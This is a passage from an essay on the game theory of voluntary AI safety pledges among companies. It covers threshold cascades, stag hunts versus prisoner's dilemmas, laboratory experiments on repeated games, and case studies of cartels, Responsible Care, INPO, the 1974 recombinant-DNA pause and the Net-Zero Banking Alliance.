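Companies also differ in how much defection they can tolerate. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the number or share of others who must join first. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

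Suppose six companies, A to F, have signed a pledge, and A leaves for reasons of its own. B will leave once one other company has left, C once two have, D once three have, E once four have and F once five have. A's exit therefore leads the other five to leave in turn. If B instead waited for two exits, only A would leave.

Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome. An observer who saw all six companies leave might conclude that none ever meant to keep the pledge, although F would have stayed through four departures. A series of exits doesn't prove a cascade either. Several large American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a joint climate pledge, within weeks of one another, but they may have been reacting to the same political pressure rather than to each other.

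Granovetter's rioters respond only to what has already happened, but a company that can look ahead will leave sooner. If F knows the other companies' thresholds, it can predict that A's exit will lead every company to leave, so it has no reason to wait for the fifth departure. If it expects A to leave next year, it may leave before A does.

### Preparing for a collapse

Schelling's model also shows how a distant risk can cause an attack today. In one version, the players take turns, and each has some chance of a senseless attack at every turn. With his payoffs and a 10% chance per turn, the total risk over six turns is 47%, and neither player attacks deliberately. Over seven turns it is 52%, which is above the 50% limit, so whoever moves first attacks at once. An attack ends Schelling's game, but a company that holds back this year and finds that a rival has cheated can usually still race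 next year. It therefore has less reason to defect first, unless it expects the rival's lead to be decisive.

A company that expects a rival to defect is more likely to begin by preparing for it. Suppose the company can get ready to race at short notice, by buying extra chips or training a model that it doesn't release, and that this lowers its payoff by half a point. If a rival then races, the company gets 2 points instead of 0, before subtracting the half point. Preparing is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance that a rival will defect is above 25%.

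Preparation also makes it safer to keep the promise. A prepared company that holds back can expect 4p + 2(1 − p) − 0.5, or 1.5 + 2p. Racing still earns 2 + p, so the company will hold back if p is at least ½, rather than the 2/3 it would need without preparation. This makes it a more dependable partner than an unprepared company with the same doubts.

Its rivals, however, may see only the chip orders, which would be the same whether the company was preparing for a collapse or planning to cause one. If they suspect the latter and lower their estimates of p far enough, they will race, and the company's precaution will have helped cause the collapse.

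### Is it a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

Fear can do this damage only if the companies would rather hold back together than race alone. Some writers think they wouldn't. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, under certain conditions, the only equilibrium of a single round is for everyone to accelerate, even though everyone would do better with restraint. No global authority can enforce an agreement, and developers can train models in secret. Developers may also see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as only a possible future one. Askell and colleagues add that a company can often move resources from responsible development into speed, which is worth more when the first to finish gets the largest reward. A company that reasons this way might see its rivals' restraint as its best chance to win.

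*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it treats as central to the case for racing. It argues that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look. If the risks are large enough and the prize small enough, racing alone is worth less to a company than joint restraint, and the game is a stag hunt.

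The companies may also have no common interest in restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this happens when the risk of disaster is low, because both firms then earn more by racing, although the public might be much worse off. In the middle range of risk, both firms would do better by pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to stop it from trying.

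Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a δ of 0.76, this happens if each company chooses once between two policies. It can release every year, or it can hold back until its rival releases and then release every year after that. Two companies that both choose to hold back get 12.5 points each, and two that both release every year get 4.2 each. If they choose different policies, the one that releases every year gets about 8.2 and the other gets only 1.2. Holding back is the better policy for a company that is at least 41% sure its rival has chosen it too.

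Different pledges may also fit different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Sharing security methods costs a company little if its rivals do the same, while shelving a finished model could cost it billions.

The prisoner's dilemma seems too simple a description of the leading companies, which watch one another closely and expect to compete for years. A stag hunt is more plausible for a model dangerous enough to ruin the company that releases it, but racing may well be the better choice for a profitable model with moderate risks, whatever the others do. The companies could also be playing different games. If one of the six would race regardless and the others know it, p is zero for the other five, and they will race even if they are sincere.

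The clearest way to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma would be to see what a company does when it is sure that every rival is holding back and that none would notice for a long time if it defected. In a stag hunt the company would hold back too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would race. The secrecy matters because the company might otherwise hold back only for fear of retaliation. Outsiders rarely see such a case, but they could look at what a company does after it receives reliable evidence that its rivals are holding back. Slowing down or staying paused would suggest a stag hunt, and speeding up would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

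Other evidence doesn't clearly show which game the companies are in. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did may mean it, or may just want them to go first. Support for binding rules doesn't settle the question, since companies in either game can prefer joint restraint to a race. OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision of its pause pledge can also be read either way.

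Experiments have the same difficulty. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. They were more likely to choose the risky option after their opponent did, and those behind tended to choose it more often than those ahead. Fearful players in a stag hunt would copy a rival's defection, but so would players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who wanted to punish it. These findings also came from exploratory analysis, after the planned hypotheses had failed.

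### When reassurance is enough

With the stag-hunt payoffs above, raising each company's estimate of p from 60% to 70% is enough to make them all hold back, even without fines or a regulator. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the same increase would not change their behavior, because each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do.

Reassurance works only if the others believe it, and the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that words alone could convince them. Even a company that plans to race wants the others to hold back, because it gets 3 points if they do and 2 if they don't. A company would therefore promise restraint whether or not it planned to race, so the others couldn't learn its plans from the promise.

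Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's argument. One version of his game had payoffs of 90, 50, 80 and 70, which become the 4, 0, 3 and 2 in the table above after subtracting 50 and dividing by 10. Without messages, both players cooperated in 21% of pairs. When one player first sent a written note stating her intended move, both cooperated in 84%. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, yet 90% of all choices were defections.

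When receivers knew that the sender had made her choice before writing the note, the results across Charness's three stag hunts were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. A company's promise to pause may be similarly unconvincing if its rivals think it has already decided what to do.

These results are encouraging, but they come from pairs of students playing for about $10. Charness also describes an experiment in which both players sent messages and each needed to be seven-eighths sure that the other would cooperate. Even after both had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time. Messages may be even less effective among six companies that each need to be 92% sure of every other.

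A company can also reassure its rivals by making it harder for itself to surprise them. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the vault that holds their money. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. For AI companies, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track the progress of unreleased models, so that rivals would soon find out if a company started racing. Rivals would still have to judge whether a company will want to keep to its current pace next year, since evaluators can only report how fast it is moving now.

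## What people do in laboratory games with a known end

When economists pay people to play a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the players seldom defect from the start, though backward induction predicts that they will. Most learn to cooperate until a few rounds before the end and then defect. With practice they defect earlier, but how much earlier depends on the payoffs, the length of the game and how many of the other players refuse to defect first.

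### Learning to defect first

For *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker paid 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld to play 25 ten-round games. The students sat in separate rooms and changed opponents after every game. If both players cooperated in a round, they earned 60 pfennigs each, and if both defected, they earned 10 each. If only one defected, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

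Cooperation took time to appear. In the fifth game, only 3 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once one player had defected, both defected in every remaining round. In the last five games, 96% of pairs did this. By then the students were trying to defect before their opponents did. The average round in which they planned to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. They played in six separate groups, and by the last game the average was 5.5 in one group but still 9.0 in another. Three students never planned to defect, and wrote that this was a matter of principle.

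Selten and Stoecker couldn't tell whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared. They proposed a simple learning rule in which a student whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier next time, and a student who defected first may wait one round longer, in case he defected too soon. In their calculations for a very large population, tiny differences in the probabilities of these changes decided the outcome. In one case, nearly all defections came in the last three rounds when the chance of moving earlier after an opponent defected first was 26.4%, but in the first three when it was 26.5%.

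### How payoffs change the speed of unravelling

Later experiments seemed to give conflicting evidence on whether cooperation unravels. In one from 1993, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5 with practice. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five experiments with 340 players and found two kinds of learning with opposite effects on cooperation. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Cooperation rises as the erratic early defections stop, even while the chosen round gets earlier.

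Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment at New York University, in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Two cooperators earned 51 points each and two defectors 39 each. A lone defector earned 63 and the victim 22 with mild payoffs, or 87 and 5 with harsh payoffs.

The table compares cooperation in the first 15 games and in later ones. "Trust needed" is how sure a player must be that the other will cooperate until someone defects, for the same strategy to earn as much as always defecting. A stag hunt has the same kind of threshold.

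| Game | Trust needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh payoffs, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1%, then 19.5% | 4.1%, then 3.2% |
| Harsh payoffs, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3%, then 57.1% | 7.9%, then 4.0% |
| Mild payoffs, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0%, then 45.2% | 10.4%, then 3.8% |
| Mild payoffs, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7%, then 88.2% | 9.0%, then 3.0% |

Players need the same level of trust to cooperate in the two games in the middle rows, and their rates of first-round cooperation were statistically indistinguishable even though one game was twice as long. Longer games therefore seem to produce more cooperation because they make cooperation more valuable, not because people struggle to reason backward through more rounds.

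Cooperation was unravelling even in the most cooperative game. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for a first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In these simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a very long time, but round-five cooperation had fallen to 9% by the thousandth game. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%.

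They also simulated the players from the most cooperative game under the harsh payoffs, and cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games. The players learned in the same way as before but stopped cooperating because defecting first earned more. If AI companies come to expect a decisive lead from releasing first, their payoffs change in the same direction.

### Why unravelling can stop

Thirty games are too few to show where unravelling ends. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues recruited 113 people online to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays. In each round, the players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 7 and the other got 1. The 94 people who finished played about 375 games each and earned $107 on average.

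Players defected earlier each day during the first week, but Mao and colleagues detected no further day-to-day change after day seven. Players cooperated in more than 84% of their choices throughout the month. Thirty-six of the 94 players were "resilient cooperators", who almost always cooperated until their partner defected, even though they earned less than the others from the second day on. The rest settled on defecting from about round eight.

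The payoffs help explain why the others stopped there. Suppose 40% of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and everyone else defects from round seven. A player who waits until round ten gains 6 points against a resilient cooperator and loses 2 against anyone else. On average, waiting earns 1.2 points more than defecting from round seven.

By the same arithmetic, if everyone except the resilient cooperators defects from round one, a player who waits until round ten to defect gains 18 points against a resilient cooperator and loses 2 against anyone else. Waiting therefore pays if more than 10% of players are resilient cooperators. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, the tipping point was also about 10%. Cooperation unravelled to the first round within 400 games when there were no resilient cooperators, but held for at least 4,000 games when they made up 40% of players.

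Embrey and colleagues were less optimistic. When they removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, unravelling sped up only a little, and the slow decline continued even in their most cooperative game. Mao and colleagues have the better evidence on this point because they watched real people for over ten times as many games. But the conditions in their experiment were unusually favourable to cooperation. The trust needed was only 11% by Embrey and colleagues' measure, and players could work out that they would meet the same people again.

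Anonymity also helped selfish players cooperate with each other for seven rounds, because each thought the other might be a resilient cooperator. In the 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty can sustain cooperation even if every player is selfish. Six AI companies know one another by name and have public records, so a company that has already broken a promise would find it hard to pass for a resilient cooperator.

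### When nobody knows which round is last

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) compared games with a known end to games with an uncertain one. In the uncertain games, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play would continue. Players cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was three in four. Expecting a longer game could explain the difference, so Dal Bó also ran games with a fixed length equal to the average length of the uncertain ones. First-round cooperation was higher when the end was uncertain. In the fixed games, cooperation started above 20% and fell as players gained experience.

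Dal Bó also tested the δ threshold, the minimum weight on the future at which cooperation can be worthwhile. He set the probability of another round at 0.5 and used two sets of payoffs, one with a threshold of 0.54 and the other with a threshold of 0.45. Both players cooperated in less than 3% of cases when the probability was just below the threshold, and in almost 19% when it was just above.

The increase is large, but the players who could have sustained cooperation still mostly failed to, perhaps because it required so much trust. A player who cooperated until the other defected would gain 5 points over always defecting if the other used the same strategy, but lose 35 if the other always defected. Cooperating was therefore worthwhile only for a player who was more than 87.5% sure that the other would use the same strategy. Embrey and colleagues note that in games with an uncertain end,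 the trust needed predicts cooperation better than the δ threshold does. So a pledge that only just satisfies the formula may be too fragile to rely on.

### Games about an AI race

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, each player acted as a company developing a new technology. "Safe" development moved a company one step forward, while "Unsafe" development moved it one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the company in front won a prize of 100, but it could lose everything. That risk rose with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

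At its main setting, the researchers' theoretical model predicts that people will choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People actually chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, so they were more careful than predicted at the two lower risk levels and far more reckless at the highest.

In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. In the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance. They also warn against reading the link as causal, since each choice depends on everything that has happened so far. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so the experiment can't show how people would act if one company's accident harmed its rivals too. The players also could not make promises to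 each other.

*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models into the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven that the researchers identified. In a separate test, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players in this game, and an even poorer one for companies.

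### Coordination, promises and penalties

Cooperation can also collapse when nobody has anything to gain by defecting alone. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment that works like a stag hunt with many hunters. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7, ten times, without talking. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell as the player's own number rose. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

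In all seven groups, the lowest number chosen ended at 1, and by the tenth round most players were choosing 1. But when people played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. If a single defector can ruin a pledge, two leading companies may be able to keep one that a large group could not.

The players in Van Huyck and his colleagues' experiment couldn't reassure each other. Messages helped pairs coordinate in Gary Charness's stag hunts, and in 2006 he and Martin Dufwenberg tested promises in a game where players could earn more by breaking them. The first player could take $5 for each of them or trust the second player. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the second player had cheated or the roll had been unlucky. The share of second players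 who chose the cooperative option was 44% without messages and 67% when they could first send a written note.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people keep promises to avoid guilt. People dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them, and a promise makes the other person count on them more. If they are right, doubt can weaken a promise even when the payoffs stay the same, because a promiser who thinks nobody believes him has less to feel guilty about. People may instead dislike breaking their word whatever anyone expects, in which case doubt would weaken promises less.

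In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied agreements with and without penalties. Groups of eight shared a resource that paid everyone less if they overused it. Groups that couldn't talk earned 21% of the maximum. A single discussion raised this to 55%, and regular discussions to 73%, although nothing bound the players to their agreements. When players could fine each other but not talk, they earned 37%, or only 9% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them.

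Groups that talked once and then voted to adopt their own system of fines did best. They enforced the agreement themselves and earned 93% of the maximum, or 90% after costs. They may have been more cooperative to begin with, but the gap is large. AI companies might do something similar if they could tell who had broken the agreement.

### From students to companies

Small stakes are the most obvious difference between these players and a company, but they may not be the most important. Multiplying every payoff in a game by a billion would not change the trust needed to cooperate, because that depends on how the payoffs compare with one another. However, small stakes do make it easier to act on principle. A ten-round game in Mao and colleagues' experiment was worth about 22 cents on average, so a resilient cooperator gave up very little by letting a partner defect first.

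Resilient cooperators in the laboratory also answered to nobody, whereas a chief executive who kept a costly promise while rivals profited from breaking theirs would have to explain this to a board and investors who could replace her. In the laboratory, players who earned less stayed in the game until the end, and their persistence seems to have stopped the unravelling. Competition might remove the companies that would play this role. Accountability could also support cooperation if a board restrained an executive who wanted to defect.

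These experiments leave out changes of leadership, since the person who cooperated in round one was still playing in round ten. A company's promise may outlast the person who made it, so even a rival that trusts the current chief executive completely has to guess what a successor would do.

Companies also get much less practice than the students in Bielefeld, who needed about a dozen games to learn to cooperate and then to start defecting earlier. AI companies may go through their race only once, so cooperation among them is unlikely to unravel through trial and error as it did in the laboratory, though executives can still reason their way to the same result. Beginners also don't cooperate reliably. In the first game of Embrey and colleagues' most cooperative version, players chose to cooperate only 48% of the time.

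Finally, players in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas learned each other's choices right after each round. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette in which players saw only an unreliable signal of each other's choices, and cooperation fell as the signal became less reliable. AI companies often have even less information about what a rival is doing with an unreleased model.

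## How voluntary programmes in other industries held up or broke down

Companies and scientists have often had to decide whether to keep a promise that no court would enforce while suspecting that others would break it. How well these promises held up depended largely on who could see a breach and what consequences the violator faced.

| | Did members expect defection? | Who could see it? | What did it cost? | What happened? |
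|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing cartels | Yes, and many planned for it | Other members, if they shared sales figures | A price war, or compensation | Average life of about five years |
| Responsible Care (chemicals, from 1989) | The rules allowed for expulsion | Emissions were public, but members graded their own compliance | Almost nothing | Members stayed, and many did little |
| INPO (nuclear power, from 1979) | Yes | Inspectors, other chief executives and the insurer | Higher premiums, lost jobs | Still operating |
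| Recombinant-DNA pause (1974–75) | Some scientists had doubts | Anyone who read the published results | Colleagues' disapproval | Held for seven months until rules replaced it |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021–25) | Some members threatened early on to leave | Exits were public, but changes in lending were hard to judge | Little, and leaving eased political pressure | Closed after large banks left |

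### Cartels that plan for cheating

Members of a price-fixing cartel face something close to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price, and none can sue another for doing so, because the agreement itself is illegal in most countries. *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a research review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006), found that cartels still lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, but many others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades.

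Cheating ended some cartels. More often, the trouble came from new firms entering the market, or from economic changes that left members unable to agree on new terms. The cartels that lasted tended to have ways for members to monitor one another and adjust the agreement. In the 1990s, for example, the producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, reported their monthly sales to one another. A producer that sold more than its yearly quota was supposed to buy the difference from one that had sold less. The cartel ended because an executive at one of the companies was informing for the FBI.

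In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that authorities had caught. Cartels with a compensation scheme like the lysine producers' were less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to. Punishment may not have caused the break-ups, since a cartel that has to punish its members is already in trouble. Changes in a firm's financial patience also affected how long a cartel lasted, as the δ formula predicts. The best-run cartels may be missing from this sample because they were never caught.

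Governments use cartel members' doubts about each other to break up cartels. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has offered automatic immunity to the first member to confess before an investigation begins. A company that would otherwise keep fixing prices now has a reason to report first if it suspects a partner is about to. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of cartels rose around the time of the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones. This is some of the best evidence that fear of defection can cause real companies to defect, although in this case the government also offered a very large reward for defecting first.

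### A pledge that members could keep on paper

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

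*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks, and reported on its own progress once a year. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

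King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. By this measure, the companies that took part at the start were dirtier than the rest and improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but mainly the non-members sped up after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate.

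King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join in later years, or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. A member that did little could still point to the programme's good reputation after an accident or in a lawsuit, so it had no reason to leave.

It is hard to say whether doubt about other members contributed to this. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, which also examined Responsible Care, suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on somebody coercing the minority who free-ride. If so, doubt about that minority matters a great deal. But a company that can use a programme's reputation to deflect criticism gains by doing little even if it trusts every other member, and this incentive would explain the emissions data just as well.

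### The selection problem

Because companies choose whether to join, comparing members with non-members can make a programme look more or less effective than it is. Dirty companies may join because they have the most to hide, which would make members look bad even if the programme helps them. Members could also look good when the programme does nothing, if companies that were going to clean up anyway join to get the credit.

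One solution is to compare each company with itself before and after it joins. When King and Lenox did this, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But the comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The number of members in the data grew only from 130 to 160.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for instrumental variables, which here means influences that would push a company to join Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed.

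"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" estimates, from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of that decline. The method assumes that what a company learns about reducing pollution at one plant doesn't help it at its other plants. If it does help, the true increase from membership would be larger, because the method would credit the programme with reductions that came from this learning.

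The same two economists got a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, a difference between accidents and pollution makes sense, because an explosion hurts the company that causes it and is widely noticed, whereas a company bears little of the harm from slightly higher emissions.

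### What outside auditors changed

In 2002, the trade association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. If the programme had failed because nobody was checking on members, its results should have improved after the audits began.

Two studies of voluntary programmes found no clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies might have missed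 a small benefit, but not a very large one.

The most likely reason is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that its emissions had fallen below a particular level. The law had also come to cover most of the programme's requirements. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond regulation in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, so an auditor who confirmed that a company followed the code was by then mostly confirming that it obeyed the law.

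Research on voluntary environmental programmes in general is only slightly more encouraging. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) combined the results of earlier studies and found that participants did not improve more than non-participants, and did worst by comparison in programmes that let them monitor themselves. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, cites several exceptions, in which studies credited voluntary programmes with real reductions in pollution. Two of these, both careful studies, found that plants certified to ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard with outside audits, cut emissions more than other plants did.

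Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so the different results are puzzling. The reason may be that plants chose to seek the ISO certificate, while the chemical association required an audit of every member, including those that had never wanted one. The researchers who studied ISO 14001 tried to correct for this self-selection, but such corrections are seldom complete.

### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

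The American nuclear industry had a similar problem with its reputation. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the utilities concluded that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. That December, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees credits INPO with much of the later improvement in safety.

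INPO's members can see much of what other members do. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the system in 2011. A team of about 20 people, some of whom worked for other utilities, inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the site, and ended with a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

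Poor grades also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities insure their plants through a jointly owned company that sees the grades and charges well-run sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably lose its cover. No utility has ever left, so a utility doesn't have to guess, the way an AI company does about its rivals, whether its peers will still be members in five years.

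However, the most famous test of INPO's power, at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant, is less flattering than INPO's reputation suggests. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that John Austin (1988), of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO first warned the company's top executives about declining standards in December 1984. It gave the plant a rating of 5 a year later and a 4 in late 1986. The executives were defensive, and the problems continued.

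On 31 March 1987, 27 months after the first warning, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The oil-spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the order. In his letter, Pate gives more of the credit to six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to improve the operators' conduct. They complained to the company's management without result, then went to the NRC. INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. An industry panel condemned the company's recovery plan, Pate asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, its co-owners and the NRC, and several top executives lost their jobs.

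INPO could therefore see the breach early but couldn't stop it without the regulator. King and Lenox draw a similar lesson from Rees's work. They add that government regulation limited competition among nuclear utilities, so a careful utility had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. Parts of the industry have since become competitive, but INPO itself reports in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that utilities still share safety information. INPO also describes a policy that allows it to take a problem to a member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and finally to suspend the utility's membership.

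Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can measure its effect by comparing members with outsiders, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did for Responsible Care. Reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, attributes this progress to the utilities' own safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO. INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

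### A pause with an end in sight

Biologists made the pledge that most resembles a pause in AI development. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were worried about creating bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, and nobody inspected laboratories for compliance, but Berg later recalled that scientists had respected it.

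The pause was short, as everyone knew it would be. The letter called for an international meeting early the next year, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The known end probably helped cooperation, whereas in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma it destroys it. A scientist who waited while a rival cheated risked falling a few months behind, not losing a whole field. A cheat also had to publish to get any credit, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

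At Asilomar, the scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions matched to the risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants. The voluntary pause therefore didn't have to hold for years while the temptation to break it grew.

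The National Institutes of Health (NIH) backed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research with the threat of lost funding. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with others to clone the gene for insulin and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe for the purpose. According to the group, it destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The journalist Nicholas Wade reported the episode in *Science* that September. A few years later, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after trying an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad. The threat to funding was therefore real, though it didn't deter everyone. It also didn't apply to companies that paid for their own research, and most of the money for frontier AI comes from companies.

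### Why the banks left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed in public over ten months. Its members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | 43 banks launch the alliance |
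| October 2022 | 19 US state attorneys general demand documents from six American members |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election |
| 6–31 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan leave, followed by Canada's six largest banks |
| March 2025 | Large Japanese banks begin to leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to loosen the alliance's climate target |
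| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
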